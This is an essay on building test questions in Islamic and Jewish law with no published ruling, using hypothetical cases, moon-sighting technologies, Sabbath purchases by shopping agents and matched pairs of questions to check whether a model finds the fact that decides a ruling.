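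Distributional contamination remains a problem. In an invented example, a test has 40 unruled questions about unusual contracts, and in 32 of them the best-supported answer is that the sale is invalid because too much is uncertain. A model that gives this answer for every unusual contract scores 80% without examining any of them. The builder then changes one fact in each of the 32 to remove the uncertainty. In the flour contract, for example, the seller now names the strain. A model that repeats the stock answer scores 0 out of 32 on the new versions, while a model that looks for the uncertainty should notice that it is gone. Two questions that differ in one fact like this are called a matched pair.

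Looking for questions that no authority has answered can make this problem worse, because the easiest way to write one is to put a new product into an old form, such as "is this new food permitted?" or "is this new contract valid?". The product may be so recent that no mufti has heard of it, but the form appears many times in the model's training data. Questions that apply a settled rule to new facts are the most exposed to this problem, because the stock answer is usually right. A stock answer is less likely to be enough when settled rules conflict, unless the conflict is also familiar.

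## Writing questions about technologies that do not yet exist

A writer who needs a question without a published ruling can invent a device and ask how religious law applies to it. Muslim and Jewish jurists have asked about imaginary things for well over a thousand years, and other jurists have objected for just as long. Their cases show how to build such a question. A careless writer may also repeat an old question without noticing, because somebody may have answered it centuries ago in a case about a bird or something else that seems unrelated to the new device.

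### Abu Hanifa's questions and Malik's refusal

Abu Hanifa (d. 767), after whom the Hanafi school is named, taught in Kufa in Iraq and was known for asking about things that had not happened. Modern writers call this hypothetical jurisprudence. According to *The Questions of Abū Hanīfa* (Hanif, 2020), critics complained that he took up too many questions and that his hypothetical ones had no practical use. Hanif thinks the two complaints are connected, because a jurist who answers many questions needs a strong theoretical grasp of the law, and jurists developed that mainly through hypothetical cases.

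In a story Hanif retells, Abu Hanifa's student Abu Yusuf left to start his own teaching circle, and Abu Hanifa sent a man there with a question. A customer leaves a garment with a bleacher for a fee of one dirham. When the customer comes back, the bleacher denies having it, but later he hands it over, bleached. Has he earned the dirham? Abu Yusuf said yes, and the man told him he was wrong. He then said no, and the man told him he was wrong again. The missing fact is when the bleacher did the work. He earns the fee only if he bleached the garment before he decided to keep it, because any work after that was for himself and not the customer.

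Another student, Zufar, first came to Abu Hanifa with a question that his own study circle could not answer. Abu Hanifa answered it, gave his reasons, and then asked two variations on it, neither of which Zufar could answer. Hanif warns that the details of such stories are hard to verify, but they suggest that Abu Hanifa asked these questions because students needed to know what would change an answer as well as the answer itself.

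Malik ibn Anas, who taught in Medina and founded the Maliki school, had less patience for such questions. Barhema (2021), in *Rooting Hypothetical Jurisprudence*, tells of an Iraqi who asked him whether a man who treads on a dead hen and forces out an egg may eat the chick that later hatches from it. Malik told him to ask about things that happen and leave the rest alone. When another man asked something similar and wanted to know why he got no reply, Malik said he would have answered a useful question.

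Barhema sorts the jurists into three camps. Malik, al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal disliked hypothetical questions, the Iraqis allowed them, and the fourteenth-century Hanbali Ibn al-Qayyim distinguished between different kinds. Those who objected argued that a jurist may use his own judgment only when he has to, and that he doesn't have to before anything has happened. They added that he might judge differently once he saw the real case, so an early answer would save no work. Some of the first generations of Muslims were afraid of permitting something forbidden. The Iraqis wanted to find the reasons behind the rulings in scripture, and they could see where a proposed reason led only by applying it to cases that had not come up.

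Barhema's best argument for the Iraqis is that some of the imaginary cases came true. Under a ruling in Hanafi books, a man may not pray while carrying a sealed bottle of urine, and she applies this to patients with a urinary catheter. Al-Bujayrimi, a jurist who died in the early nineteenth century, ruled that a pilgrim who rides a bird over Arafat, the plain where pilgrims must stand during the hajj, has not met the requirement, because the air above Arafat is not part of it. The catheter example is less convincing than the bird, since a patient can't put down a catheter as a healthy man can a bottle, and necessity often changes a ruling.

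The division into camps is also less clear than it looks, because later members of the schools were willing to consider imagined cases, whatever their founders thought. Al-Bujayrimi was a Shafi'i, and Barhema takes another of her examples, about a woman who becomes pregnant from semen left in a bathhouse, from commentaries on a Maliki manual. Hanif describes al-Shafi'i's own major work as a formidable response to Abu Hanifa's questions, with questions of its own.

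### The Talmud's impossible cases

The Talmud contains the same argument. A student called Pelimo asked Rabbi Judah the Prince where a man with two heads should put his tefillin, the small leather boxes that Jewish men wear on the arm and head for prayer. Rabbi Judah told him to choose between exile and excommunication. Then a man came in, said his newborn son had two heads, and asked how much he owed the priest for redeeming a firstborn.

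In *Hypothetical Questions, Two-Headed People and the Unity of Am Yisra'el*, Blau compares this with the better-known case of Rabbi Yirmiyah. Under the Mishnah, a young bird found within fifty cubits of a dovecote belongs to the dovecote's owner, and one found further away belongs to the finder. Rabbi Yirmiyah asked about a bird with one foot on each side of the line, and his colleagues threw him out of the study house. Yet elsewhere the rabbis calmly discuss whether an animal counts as a firstborn if a weasel carried it out of the womb in its mouth, then put it back to be born.

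Commentators have tried to explain the difference. Rabbenu Tam, a twelfth-century authority, thought Rabbi Yirmiyah's offence was asking a question whose answer an earlier passage had already made clear. He denied that the rarity of the case was the problem, since the Mishnah itself rules on a bird exactly midway between two dovecotes. Yisrael Lipschutz, writing in the nineteenth century, proposed that an impossible case is fair if it brings out a principle. The rabbis must define what it means to "open the womb" to answer the weasel question, but they learn nothing from the case of the straddling bird.

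Wolf (2020), in *Haven't I Told You Not to Take Yourself outside of the Law?*, doubts that Rabbi Yirmiyah's questions were themselves the problem. She examines four passages in which he gets into trouble and finds that other rabbis ask much the same questions without getting into trouble. In one, he asks about the betrothal of an animal-shaped fetus, and a colleague concludes that he was trying to be funny. A little later, Rabbi Ada bar Matna asks about a human form found inside an animal, and the Talmud treats the question seriously. Wolf reads Rabbi Yirmiyah as a character through whom the Talmud's editors expressed unease about how abstract their own work had become. If she is right, Lipschutz hasn't explained why Rabbi Yirmiyah was expelled, but Lipschutz's test is still a good one for an exam question.

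Both of those exchanges begin with an anonymous voice asking what legal difference the case would make, which is a good question to ask of any draft.

Rabbi Michael Abraham defends the strange cases as a kind of laboratory. A physicist removes air and friction to isolate one force, and the rabbis remove inconvenient facts to isolate one rule. His example in *Okimtas* is a husband who divorces his wife by putting the document into her slave's hand. Under the relevant principle, a slave is legally like the owner's courtyard, which can receive things on her behalf. But a courtyard stays in place and its owner has to be the one guarding it, while a slave walks about and has a mind of his own. The Talmud therefore specifies that the slave is asleep and tied up. The case matters little in itself, but removing those two obstacles leaves only the comparison with a courtyard.

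In a second essay, *Strange Discussions in the Gemara*, Abraham applies this to the flying camel, which stands for any unknown way of travelling very fast. The question is whether the law has to allow for such a possibility. He treats wheat that fell from the clouds as a way of asking whether wheat for a Temple offering must have grown in the ground, a question he says laboratory-grown wheat has now made practical. But he also reports Rashi's explanation that a storm had lifted a ship full of wheat into the sky. An imaginary case isolates a principle only if its background facts are right, and on Rashi's reading this case can't test whether the wheat must have grown in the ground, because the ship's wheat presumably did.

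### Old analogues and reasonable refusals

A test writer should first recognize that an imaginary device may have an old analogue. One example is the earlier question of whether two men with linked brains count as one or two towards a prayer quorum. Blau retells a midrash, a rabbinic story, in which a two-headed heir demands a double share of his father's estate. King Solomon has one head blindfolded and hot water poured on the other. If the blindfolded head cries out, they are one person and get one share.

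The story is a near precedent for the quorum question, but it doesn't settle it, because the story is about pain and the linked men share intentions. If the writer had made the men share pain, a model could copy Solomon's answer.

Old jurists had no words for machines and attributed their impossible cases to miracles, demons, winds and birds, so the writer has to look for analogues under those headings. In the midrash, the king of the demons produces the two-headed man. Barhema uses the example of a dead man brought back to life by a miracle to discuss organ transplants.

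The second consequence is that declining to answer can be a legitimate reply. If a question names the Maliki school and a model responds that Malik told people to ask about what actually happens, it has reported a real position, though it may also be avoiding the question. Later Malikis did answer hypothetical questions, so a good refusal would have to explain why this one isn't worth answering, and the marking standard has to specify in advance how much credit such a refusal earns. A Jewish version of the same reply would be that the case has no legal consequence, which is a fair response to a question about a bird with one foot on each side of a line.

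The wording of a question can make refusals less likely. "Assume that this device exists and that a patient has asked you about it" removes the objection that nothing has happened. This is better than pretending that the device is already on sale, because a well-informed model may correct the false claim instead of answering.

### From a rule to a device

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a rule whose operative feature is known, at least roughly. If nobody can say what the rule depends on, no examiner can say what a new case should depend on either.
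2. Find two facts that have always occurred together in the cases the rule was made for, and invent a device that separates them.
3. State every physical fact that a jurist would ask about.
4. Remove any science-fiction detail that changes nothing. To test a detail, replace it with another and ask whether the ruling could change.
5. Name the school, and the individual authority too if followers of the same school follow different ones.
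6. List the nearest existing rulings with the reason for each, and keep the list with the question.

In practice, writers do the sixth step early, because they usually learn what the operative feature might be from existing rulings. The rules on sighting the new moon are a good example.

### What jurists have ruled about telescopes and cameras

Islamic months are lunar. A new month begins if someone sees the new crescent after sunset on the twenty-ninth day of the current month. Otherwise, the current month lasts thirty days. The Prophet told Muslims to start and end the Ramadan fast on seeing the moon, and most jurists have taken this to rule out calculating its position instead.

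Sunni authorities have mostly accepted telescopes for sighting the new moon. *Optical Aid to Sight the New Moon*, a collection of rulings, includes one by the Indian Hanafi scholar Ashraf Ali Thanwi, who held that the same rules apply with or without optical help. In another, the seminary Dar al-Uloom Zakariyya compares these instruments to eyeglasses and adds that they don't show anything that isn't there. IslamQA's *There is nothing wrong with sighting the moon* gives the view of the Saudi scholar Ibn Baz, who accepted a sighting by telescope after sunset because it is "still a visual sighting and is not calculation". Another IslamQA page reports that the Saudi fatwa committee also permits telescopes but rejects astronomical data.

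Shia jurists disagree more about using telescopes to sight the crescent. The Encyclopedia of Contemporary Jurisprudence's *Seeing the Crescent with aided Eye* lists Khomeini, Khu'i and Sistani among those who reject telescopes, and Bahjat, Fadil Lankarani and Khamenei among those who accept them. Iqra Online's *Birth of the Moon* describes a consensus for naked-eye sighting that lasted until about forty years ago. A test builder who took the answer from an older Shia manual would therefore miss the current dispute.

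Opponents argue that the Quran makes the crescents a calendar for people in general, so people in general must be able to see them. They also say that a telescope often shows the moon a night early, which would mean that the first Muslims regularly fasted on the wrong days. Supporters reply that the Prophet's followers did their duty with the means they had. They add that "seeing" in the hadiths isn't restricted to the naked eye, and some cite a narration that lets a sharp-eyed man act on a crescent that others can't see. Opponents answer that such a man still sees the crescent with his naked eye.

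Cameras are a harder case. Astronomical cameras usually contain a CCD (charge-coupled device), a chip that turns light into electrical signals and can reveal objects too faint to see through a telescope. *Use of CCD in moonsighting*, a Hanafi fatwa that Muftis Abdul Rahman Mangera and Zubair Patel approved, rejects using CCDs to sight the moon. Its argument is that ru'ya, the Arabic word for sighting, literally means observing with the eye, while a CCD converts the light into other formats before anything is visible. The fatwa presents this as a position "for the time being", with a fuller study to follow.

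Malaysia's national fatwa committee, by contrast, permitted imaging in a ruling published by the government's Islamic affairs department (JAKIM, 2021). The committee required two upright Muslim witnesses for an image, although an ordinary Ramadan sighting needs only one. In *Criterion for Sighting the Crescent*, Khamenei accepts telescopes but calls computerised photography "problematic" when it doesn't clearly count as sighting.

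| Authority | Telescope | Camera or digital image | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanwi (Hanafi) | Counts | – | Same rules as for unaided sight |
| *Use of CCD in moonsighting* (Hanafi) | – | Does not count, for now | The light is converted before it is visible |
| Ibn Baz (Saudi) | Counts | – | It is sight, not calculation |
| JAKIM (Malaysia) | Counts | Counts under set conditions | None given |
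| Khamenei (Shia) | Counts | Doubtful | People must be able to say that they saw the moon |
| Shahrudi and Sani'i (Shia) | Does not count | Camera counts | Only conventional means of seeing are valid |
| Khu'i (Shia) | Only for finding where to look | – | The crescent must be visible to people generally |

Within Shia law, Khamenei reaches nearly opposite results from Shahrudi and Sani'i. A Shia version of the question therefore has to name the jurist instead of just saying "Answer according to Shia law."

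### Four drafts of one question

When a person sees the moon with the naked eye, its light enters the eye and the view is live. Both are still true with a telescope. With a CCD picture on a screen, the moon's light stops at the chip and the person looks at a picture. Because both things change together, it is hard to tell which one matters. The Hanafi fatwa mentions the conversion of the light, but someone relying on the literal meaning of "seeing" could equally object that the person saw a picture and not the moon.

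A visual implant would convert the moon's light, as a camera does, without producing a picture to look at, and the wearer would say that he saw the moon. A telescope can already produce a picture without conversion, by projecting the moon's own light onto a sheet of ground glass. The drafts below are invented.

> **Draft 1.** In 2045 a Muslim with an AI-powered neural eye linked to a network of orbital cameras sees the new moon. Has Ramadan begun?

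This repeats the problem of the bleacher. If the software draws a crescent where calculation puts one, the man has in effect consulted an almanac, and the Saudi committee's answer would be no. If it passes on light from the moon, the answer may be yes. A model could pick either and be right about half the cases. The orbital cameras add another difficulty, since a camera in space has no sunset in the ordinary sense. The draft also doesn't name a school, and its date and the word "AI" only suggest that the answer should sound futuristic.

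> **Draft 2.** Answer according to the Hanafi school. A blind man in Bradford has an implant that carries signals from a camera to his optic nerve. The camera is on a mountain in Morocco. Its software combines 300 exposures and raises the contrast until a crescent appears, and the man sees it. Does this count as sighting the moon?

The draft now describes the implant clearly, but it has three unusual features, and a model could reach an answer using only one of them. It could draw on an old dispute about distance and reply that a crescent over Morocco doesn't start the month in England. It could also object to the combined exposures, a technique astronomers already use. UAE Ministry of Education's *Observation of the Eid Crescent online for the first time* describes observers combining up to 300 telescope pictures, adjusting the contrast if they still can't see the moon, and broadcasting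 the screen live. Neither answer would have to mention the implant.

> **Draft 3.** Answer according to the Hanafi school. A blind man has an implant that sends his optic nerve a live signal from a camera on a hill outside his town. Nothing stores or alters the images. After sunset on the 29th of Sha'ban, the month before Ramadan, he sees the new crescent. Must the town begin fasting?

The camera is still distant, but it shares the town's horizon, so the distance no longer matters. A jurist would still ask whether an ordinary person standing beside the camera could have seen the crescent. If not, the man has better sight than his neighbours, and the question becomes one about the law on sharp-sighted witnesses. That law has its own literature, which *Ḥadīd al-Baṣar in the Thought of Ibn Ḥajar al-Haytamī* (Anaam, Basthoni and colleagues, 2026) applies to moon testimony in Indonesia. The last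 sentence also brings in how many witnesses a community needs, so a model could answer that one man isn't enough and stop there.

> **Draft 4.** Answer according to the Hanafi school. Assume the device described here exists and is lawful to use. Ahmed is blind because his retinas no longer work. A camera on a hill outside his town turns light into an electrical signal, and an implant passes the signal to his optic nerve with no noticeable delay. He sees what a person with ordinary eyesight would see from beside the camera, at the same size and brightness. There is no screen, and nothing in the system stores, combines or alters the images. After sunset on the 29th of Sha'ban, the month before Ramadan, Ahmed sees the new crescent. It is bright enough for an ordinary eye to see, but nobody else is looking. Has he seen the moon in the sense that obliges him to fast the next day? Give your reasons,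 and name one fact that would change your answer.

Draft 4 is longer and duller than the first, but a model can no longer answer without addressing the implant. Asking about Ahmed's own fast gives the answer a practical consequence and avoids the rules about witnesses. Assuming the device is lawful keeps the model from discussing whether the surgery is allowed. Making Ahmed blind ensures that he did not also see the moon with his own eyes, much as tying up the slave ensured that he would not walk off.

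There is a reasonable case on each side. The case against Ahmed is that his eyes play no part, and that the conversion that troubled the muftis in the CCD fatwa happens here too. The case for him is that he has seen something that was really there, which is what the seminary stressed about telescopes, and has calculated nothing. One definition of ru'ya in the dictionary entry printed under the CCD fatwa is looking "with the eye and the heart", which a good answer might use or explain away. Some Hanafis would probably say that the CCD fatwa already settles the question. But it comes from one institution, which called its own position temporary and didn't say in the fatwa whether a picture without conversion would have been acceptable.

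The question's difficulty depends on the school. Khu'i held that the month begins once the crescent is visible to ordinary eyes, and that any proof of this is enough, even if nobody has looked. Draft 4 states that the crescent was bright enough for an ordinary eye. For a follower of Khu'i, the implant therefore hardly matters as long as it is reliable, and the question only tests whether the model knows Khu'i's view. The writer would have to change the crescent's brightness to make the question difficult again.

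Draft 4 is also easy to turn into a matched pair. In the second version, the system loses the signal and fills in the crescent from an astronomical table, which should reverse the answer.

A religious authority may already have ruled on the question in Draft 4. A single search in Arabic found no ruling on such an implant, but one search is not enough to show that none exists. A proper search would cover at least English, Urdu and Turkish as well, and would look for rulings on watching the moon by live broadcast. It should also cover the crude visual implants that some blind patients already have, which receive their signal from a camera mounted on glasses.

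### Common failures

Missing facts are the most common fault and the easiest to repair. The writer can find them by asking someone trained in the school what they would want to know before answering the draft question. Sometimes a writer leaves a fact out deliberately to see whether the student notices, as Abu Hanifa did in his question about the bleacher. That is a legitimate test, but the marking guide then has to give full credit for "it depends on when he did the work" and none for a confident yes or no.

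A question about a new device can also repeat a case that jurists have already ruled on. Thanwi's ruling on telescopes covers a contact lens that magnifies twenty times, unless the lens does something else as well. A headset that shows the moon on two tiny screens repeats the CCD case, and an air taxi hovering over Arafat repeats al-Bujayrimi's case of the bird. The writer can catch these repeats by describing the device only in words that a jurist of 1700 would have known. Described this way, the air taxi case is about a man who flies over Arafat, which anyone who has read the commentary will recognise. Ahmed's case is about a blind man who sees what is visible from a distant hill, so the search should also cover old discussions of people who saw faraway things by a miracle.

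Some questions look difficult but only test a numerical cutoff. Malaysia's criteria for the crescent moon require it to be at least 3° above the horizon and 6.4° from the sun. A question about a crescent 6.3° from the sun resembles Rabbi Yirmiyah's question about the bird, because the rule gives the answer without revealing a principle. In another exchange, Rabbi Yirmiyah questioned whether the rabbis could really tell if grain had reached a third of its growth. Rabbi Zeira replied that all the sages' limits are exact, and that a ritual bath needs forty measures of water and is invalid if it is a drop short. The Malaysian figures are also provisional, so the answer to the 6.3° question might change for reasons unrelated to legal reasoning.

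The last failure is to choose a technology that authorities are already studying. CCD imaging would once have been a good subject. Now the Arabic study *حقيقة تقنية السي سي دي (ccd) وحكم الاعتماد عليها في إثبات الأهلة* explains the technique and examines whether it can establish the new month, covering both live and stacked images. Al-Shaykh's book *دخول الشهور الهجرية بتقنية منظار الـسي سي دي* also addresses the subject. The muftis behind the Hanafi fatwa have promised more, and Malaysia has official guidelines. An authority could issue a new ruling on stacked images after the writer finishes a question about them but before a model takes the test.

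A ruling may be coming soon if there are already provisional answers or academic studies, or if people can already buy the product. A more distant technology is safer, but the writer has to state how the device works, and for something a century away those facts would be guesses that a jurist could reasonably dispute. An implant like Ahmed's is a fair compromise for now, because engineers can already describe the camera, the signal and the nerve. If visual implants become good enough to show a crescent, patients will start asking muftis about them.

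## Writing questions that combine familiar facts in a new way

A writer can also create a new question without inventing a device, by combining ordinary facts that jurists have ruled on only separately. Rabbis have ruled on shops that take orders automatically on the Sabbath, on orders placed in advance, and on business between countries where the Sabbath begins at different times. A question that involves all three may still be open.

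A purchase that a software agent completes on the Jewish Sabbath (Friday evening to Saturday night) is a good example because it could already happen. University at Buffalo (2026) reports that AI agents can already find and pay for products, although most people surveyed by the consultancy Bain wouldn't want an agent to complete a purchase on its own.

The rabbis of the Talmud banned buying and selling on the Sabbath because people who trade tend to write things down, which is forbidden labour. But a person may start a process on Friday and leave it running, such as opening a water channel to irrigate a field the next day. *Internet Business* (Stein, 2026) explains how rabbis disagree about sales that run by themselves. Akiva Eiger (1761–1838) held that a sale breaks the ban if it takes effect on the Sabbath, even if the parties arranged everything earlier. The Maharshag (1860–1930) still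 let a Jew leave a vending machine running. He read Eiger as forbidding only sales arranged specifically for the Sabbath, and the owner of a vending machine doesn't mind which day he sells on. Other authorities reject this reading and would require business websites to close on the Sabbath too.

### The factor table

The writer starts by listing the facts on which existing rulings depend, and a survey of rulings is the quickest place to find them. Sefaria's *Closing a Website for Shabbat and Yom Tov* covers six issues, including whether tools must rest, how an open business looks to other people, and whether the owner may keep what he earns. Each issue suggests a fact to vary. For example, rabbis forbid payment for a service performed on the Sabbath, such as babysitting, but allow payment for goods, so the writer could vary whether a business sells goods or services, but not the colour of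 the goods, since no ruling depends on it.

| Factor | Values | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the agent | The buyer; a company with non-Jewish owners | A Jew's tools may work on the Sabbath, but he may not tell a non-Jew to work for him then |
| When an order placed on Thursday takes effect | At a fixed time on Saturday; when the price falls, with no day named; not before Sunday | Eiger's ruling and the dispute about its scope |
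| Who fills the order | Machines; a non-Jewish worker | The limits on using a non-Jew's work |
| Whose time zone has the Sabbath at the moment of purchase | The buyer's only; the shop's only; both | Rabbis disagree about whose time counts |

The other facts stay the same in every question: the buyer keeps the Sabbath, she orders goods on a Thursday, and non-Jews own the shop. Typing an order on the Sabbath would break it regardless of the other facts, so including Sabbath orders would only add easy cases.

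The factors have 2, 3, 2 and 3 values, which makes 36 cases. The writer then strikes out the cases that already have an answer. The rulings below are real, but the counts are invented, because nobody has searched the literature for these 36 cases.

| Group | Cases | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase fixed for Saturday, during the buyer's Sabbath | 8 | Already ruled: Eiger forbids it and the Maharam Schick disagrees |
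| Purchase takes effect on Sunday and machines fill the order | 6 | Already ruled: Yisroel Belsky permits website sales that bind nobody until the Sabbath ends |
| Sabbath in the shop's time zone only, except for two cases in the row above | 10 | Follow plainly from existing rulings |
| The rest | 12 | Open |

The ten cases follow from two rulings on buyers and business owners whose own Sabbath has not begun. An answer on Yeshiva.co allows an American to order from an automated Israeli website when it is already the Sabbath in Israel. The Jewish Press (2023) allows an American to use non-Jewish call-centre workers in India on the same basis. Sending the order through software does not affect the grounds for either ruling.

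In eight of the 12 open cases, the buyer's software makes the purchase when the price falls. In the other four, the sale takes effect on Sunday, but a non-Jewish worker may pack the goods on Saturday. These four cases separate two reasons for the ban on instructing a non-Jew. According to The Jewish Press, the rabbis objected to a Jew talking about forbidden work, and they also regarded the worker as the Jew's agent. If the buyer's software sends the instruction on Saturday, she has said nothing that day, but the worker may still be acting for her.

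A real search would probably rule out more cases. Kushner's book *Commerce and Shabbos* covers auctions, websites and time zones, and The Jewish Press (2020) discusses an order for American shares that goes through after the Sabbath has begun for the buyer in Israel. Keeping the table small also helps, because a fifth factor with three values would raise the total to 108 cases, and the writer would have to check every one.

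### Telling a new combination from a settled one

A case with no published ruling can still be a poor test question. The writer should ask whether competent jurists of the school would all cite the same rule and need no further reasoning. If so, the combination is already settled, however odd the facts look.

When a jurist cites a rule but hesitates to apply it, the case is probably new. One rabbi on Yeshiva.co considers a person in New York who, during the Sabbath there, gets help from somebody in a place where the Sabbath is over. Earlier authorities, including the Taz and the Rashba, let a Jew who can't do some work himself, for example because he began his Sabbath early, ask another Jew to do it if the work is permitted in itself. The rabbi's "halachic intuition" is that the New York case is worse, because the person wants something done in New York during New York's Sabbath. He asks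 whether the Taz and the Rashba would extend their leniency that far.

Sometimes all the relevant rules agree. Suppose a Jewish shopkeeper schedules automatic sales for Saturday morning, under his own name and on his own premises. Eiger's ruling forbids this, and so does the view that business as usual destroys the character of the day. Perhaps nobody has ruled on this exact case, but a model could apply either rule and reach the right answer.

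Conflict between settled rules makes a better question. This invented example is one of the 12 open cases:

> Answer according to Orthodox Ashkenazic practice. Rivka lives in New York and keeps the Sabbath. On Thursday she tells a shopping agent on her own computer to buy a particular lamp when its price falls below $80. She doesn't specify a day. The price falls on Saturday morning, while she is in synagogue, and the agent buys the lamp from a New York shop owned by non-Jews. Under the shop's terms the lamp becomes hers at once. Only machines handle the order. Does this purchase break the ban on buying and selling on the Sabbath? Name the fact that matters most to your answer.

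The *Shulchan Aruch* supports Rivka. It allows a Jew to give a non-Jew money before the Sabbath to buy something, as long as the Jew doesn't tell him to buy it on the Sabbath. OU Torah's *Keeping a Website Open on Shabbos* concludes that the rabbis forbade active transactions but not passive ones.

But unlike a non-Jew who takes the money, Rivka's agent is not a person who chooses when to act. The vending machine is also a weaker precedent than it seems. *Can I Let My AI Agent Run on Shabbat*, an answer on Chabad.org, gives two reasons why rabbis allowed it: the process was automatic, and the customer started the sale. Rivka's purchase is just as automatic, but her own software starts it. The Chabad answer is the nearest precedent because it also discusses agents that handle payments, but it refers specific cases to a rabbi.

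The case may therefore depend on whether the agent's act counts as Rivka's. Rabbis have faced this problem with email. Ohr Somayach's *Sending E-mail to a place where it is still Shabbat* discusses whether the distant mail server is independent of the sender or an extension of him, as if he had "really long arms".

The existing rules don't clearly cover some combinations of facts. The Torah requires a Jew's animals to rest on the Sabbath, and the accepted law exempts his tools. It isn't obvious whether an AI agent that decides for itself what the household needs should be treated like an animal or a tool. Axios' *Can Jews run AI on Shabbat?* (2026) reports that rabbis now discuss when an AI would be human enough to need rest, and JNS's *Do Shabbat rules apply to smart devices* describes a symposium in Jerusalem in May 2026 on devices that seem to think. The writer can often make such a question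 answerable by removing whichever fact the rules don't cover. For example, Rivka's agent buys one named lamp at a price she chose, so it doesn't have to decide what the household needs.

### How to build a matched pair

A matched pair of questions can show whether a model has found the feature that decides the ruling. The writer starts from a ruling with a stated reason. For example, OU Torah permits a business website, even under Eiger's ruling, because the site sells all week and nobody has chosen the Sabbath for the sales. The versions below are invented.

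> **Version A.** Follow Akiva Eiger's ruling as the Maharshag understood it. A Jewish shopkeeper has a fully automated website that takes orders at any hour, every day of the week. Non-Jewish customers sometimes buy from it on Saturday, and each sale takes effect on payment. Do the Saturday sales break the ban on buying and selling on the Sabbath?
>
> **Version B.** The facts are the same, except that the website takes orders only from 9 a.m. to noon on Saturday.
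>
> **Version C.** The facts are the same, except that the website takes orders only from 9 a.m. to noon, every day of the week.

The published answer to Version A is no. In Version B, the shopkeeper has arranged every sale for the Sabbath, which removes the reason for leniency, so the answer should be yes. A model that copies the published ruling about websites gets Version B wrong. This is the strongest form of matched pair because one question has a published ruling and the other changes the fact that ruling depends on.

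Version A is also paired with Version C, and the answer should be the same for both. Without this second pair, a model that reversed its answer whenever the opening hours changed would appear to apply the rule correctly.

If one ruling already covers both versions of a question, a model can copy both answers. The Yeshiva.co answer on Israeli websites permits an automated order and forbids one that makes somebody in Israel work, so a model could copy both answers in that pair from it. The 21 items in *IslamicLegalBench* that compare rules have the same weakness. One example from Elmahjub and colleagues is whether the conditions for exchanging gold for gold differ from those for exchanging gold for silver, and the answer comes from a legal text.

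The two versions of a question must differ in only one legal fact. Moving a shop from Jerusalem to London changes the time zone, but it probably also changes whether the workers are Jewish, and a model could answer correctly from either difference. The writer can prevent this by specifying the same religion for the workers in both versions. The versions should also be about the same length, because an added sentence stands out.

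Some pairs should start from a forbidden sale and make it permissible, for instance by adding Belsky's term that nothing is binding until the Sabbath ends. If every change made the ruling stricter, a model could learn that a strange detail means "forbidden". The cases that the writer struck out of the factor table are useful here because they already have answers. Marking is easier if each version is limited to the ban on buying and selling. A rabbi might object to all three websites because they detract from the dignity of the day, and a broader question would let a model give that answer every time.

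### Legal distinctions and analogy

Muslim jurists have collected pairs like these since about the early eleventh century. Books of legal distinctions (furuq) list cases that are "similar in appearance, but contradictory in their ruling" and explain the difference. Saba (2017), in *What's the Difference?*, counts 36 such works.

One of his examples comes from the Shafi'i jurist Abd Allah al-Juwayni. A worshipper must form the intention to pray as he begins, but he may form the intention to fast well before the fast starts. Both are acts of worship, so the difference looks like a contradiction. Al-Juwayni explains that a person can intend to pray and begin at once, but can't do the same with a fast.

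Saba traces books of distinctions partly to formal debate. A jurist would apply the reason for one ruling to another case, and his opponent would object that the two cases differed. If the jurist had no reply, he might seem to contradict his own school. The books gave him replies. A matched pair tests a model in much the same way, since the examiner is in effect asking why the second case should follow the first.

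Al-Juwayni also separates distinctions by how firm the rulings are. In most pairs, the school agrees on both cases. In others, al-Shafi'i or his later followers gave a firm answer to only one. A test writer should check which kind a pair is, because only the first kind has two firm answers.

Al-Shafi'i ruled that an employee in his employer's workshop is not liable for goods destroyed in his hands, but gave two opposing opinions on whether an independent worker is liable. Al-Juwayni explains that an independent worker has sole possession of the goods, while goods in a workshop remain in the owner's possession. A writer could use this to invent two cases, one in which a phone is destroyed while an employee repairs it at the workshop, and another in which this happens while he works alone at home. Repeating "employees are not liable" in the second case would ignore that the reason for the ruling,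 the owner's possession, no longer applies. But the correct answer to that case is less definite, since only one of al-Shafi'i's two opinions would make the employee liable.

A distinction in one of these books may also be a later jurist's defence of rulings he already accepted, so changing the stated reason won't always change the ruling. For example, a man with an accurate watch could form his intention to fast at the exact second of dawn, but no Shafi'i jurist would forbid him to form it the night before. The writer also shouldn't copy a pair from one of the books, because models may have been trained on them. It is safer to keep the distinction and find new facts for it.

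Responsa also combine analogy and distinction. In *Studies in Responsa Literature* (Bányai and Komoróczy, 2011), Tamás Turán gives the example of rabbis who debated from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century whether printing counts as writing. To build a pair from one of their rulings, the writer would have to know which feature of writing the rabbi had in mind. Turán shows that early responsa often don't reveal this kind of reasoning. Many are very short, and one states that legal rulings are not meant for people to expound the reasons behind them. A responsum that leaves out its reasons is a poor starting point for a pair, however famous its author.

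A comparison can also fail because no analogy fits well. Turán describes a responsum by the Hakham Zvi, who asked whether a golem, a legendary artificial man, counts towards a prayer quorum. The Hakham Zvi tried several analogies, and Turán finds none of them particularly convincing. A writer who can find only unconvincing analogies probably has a case that the rules don't cover.

### When jurists disagree about the operative feature

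Versions A and B differ only for someone who accepts the Maharshag's reading of Eiger. The *Avnei Nezer*, a collection of responsa, explains Eiger's ruling differently. In its account, a sale needs the seller's will at the moment it takes effect, since it would fail if he died before then. A seller whose sale takes effect on the Sabbath therefore takes part in it that day, whatever day he had in mind. Another answer on Yeshiva.co relies on Eiger and the *Avnei Nezer* to forbid even sales that complete automatically on the Sabbath. For a rabbi who follows them, all three versions break the ban, and a model that gave the same answer for all three would be right.

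Time zones raise a similar problem. The Jewish Press reported in 2020 that Shraga Feivish Shneebalg of London ruled that a factory's local time applies. Other authorities look first at whether it is the Sabbath for the Jew who gives the instruction. A builder who followed Shneebalg might have to restore the six struck-out cases in which a non-Jew fills the order during the shop's Sabbath.

Islamic law allows for this kind of disagreement. Komath (2024), in *Defeasible Reasoning in Islamic Legal Theory*, explains that medieval jurists regarded most analogies as plausible but not certain, so two jurists could reasonably reach opposite conclusions. He retells a story in which the Prophet told his companions not to pray the afternoon prayer until they reached a certain tribe. The time for the prayer began to run out while they were still travelling. Some took the instruction literally and waited,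 while others thought he had only meant them to hurry, and prayed. The Prophet accepted both readings.

Before testing any model, the test builder asks jurists of the named school to answer both versions of a question, because a neat pair doesn't prove that the ruling depends on the feature that differs. Each jurist works alone and sees the versions in mixed order, without knowing which one has a published ruling. For each version, the jurist gives an answer and names the fact it depends on. The builder keeps these answers with their date.

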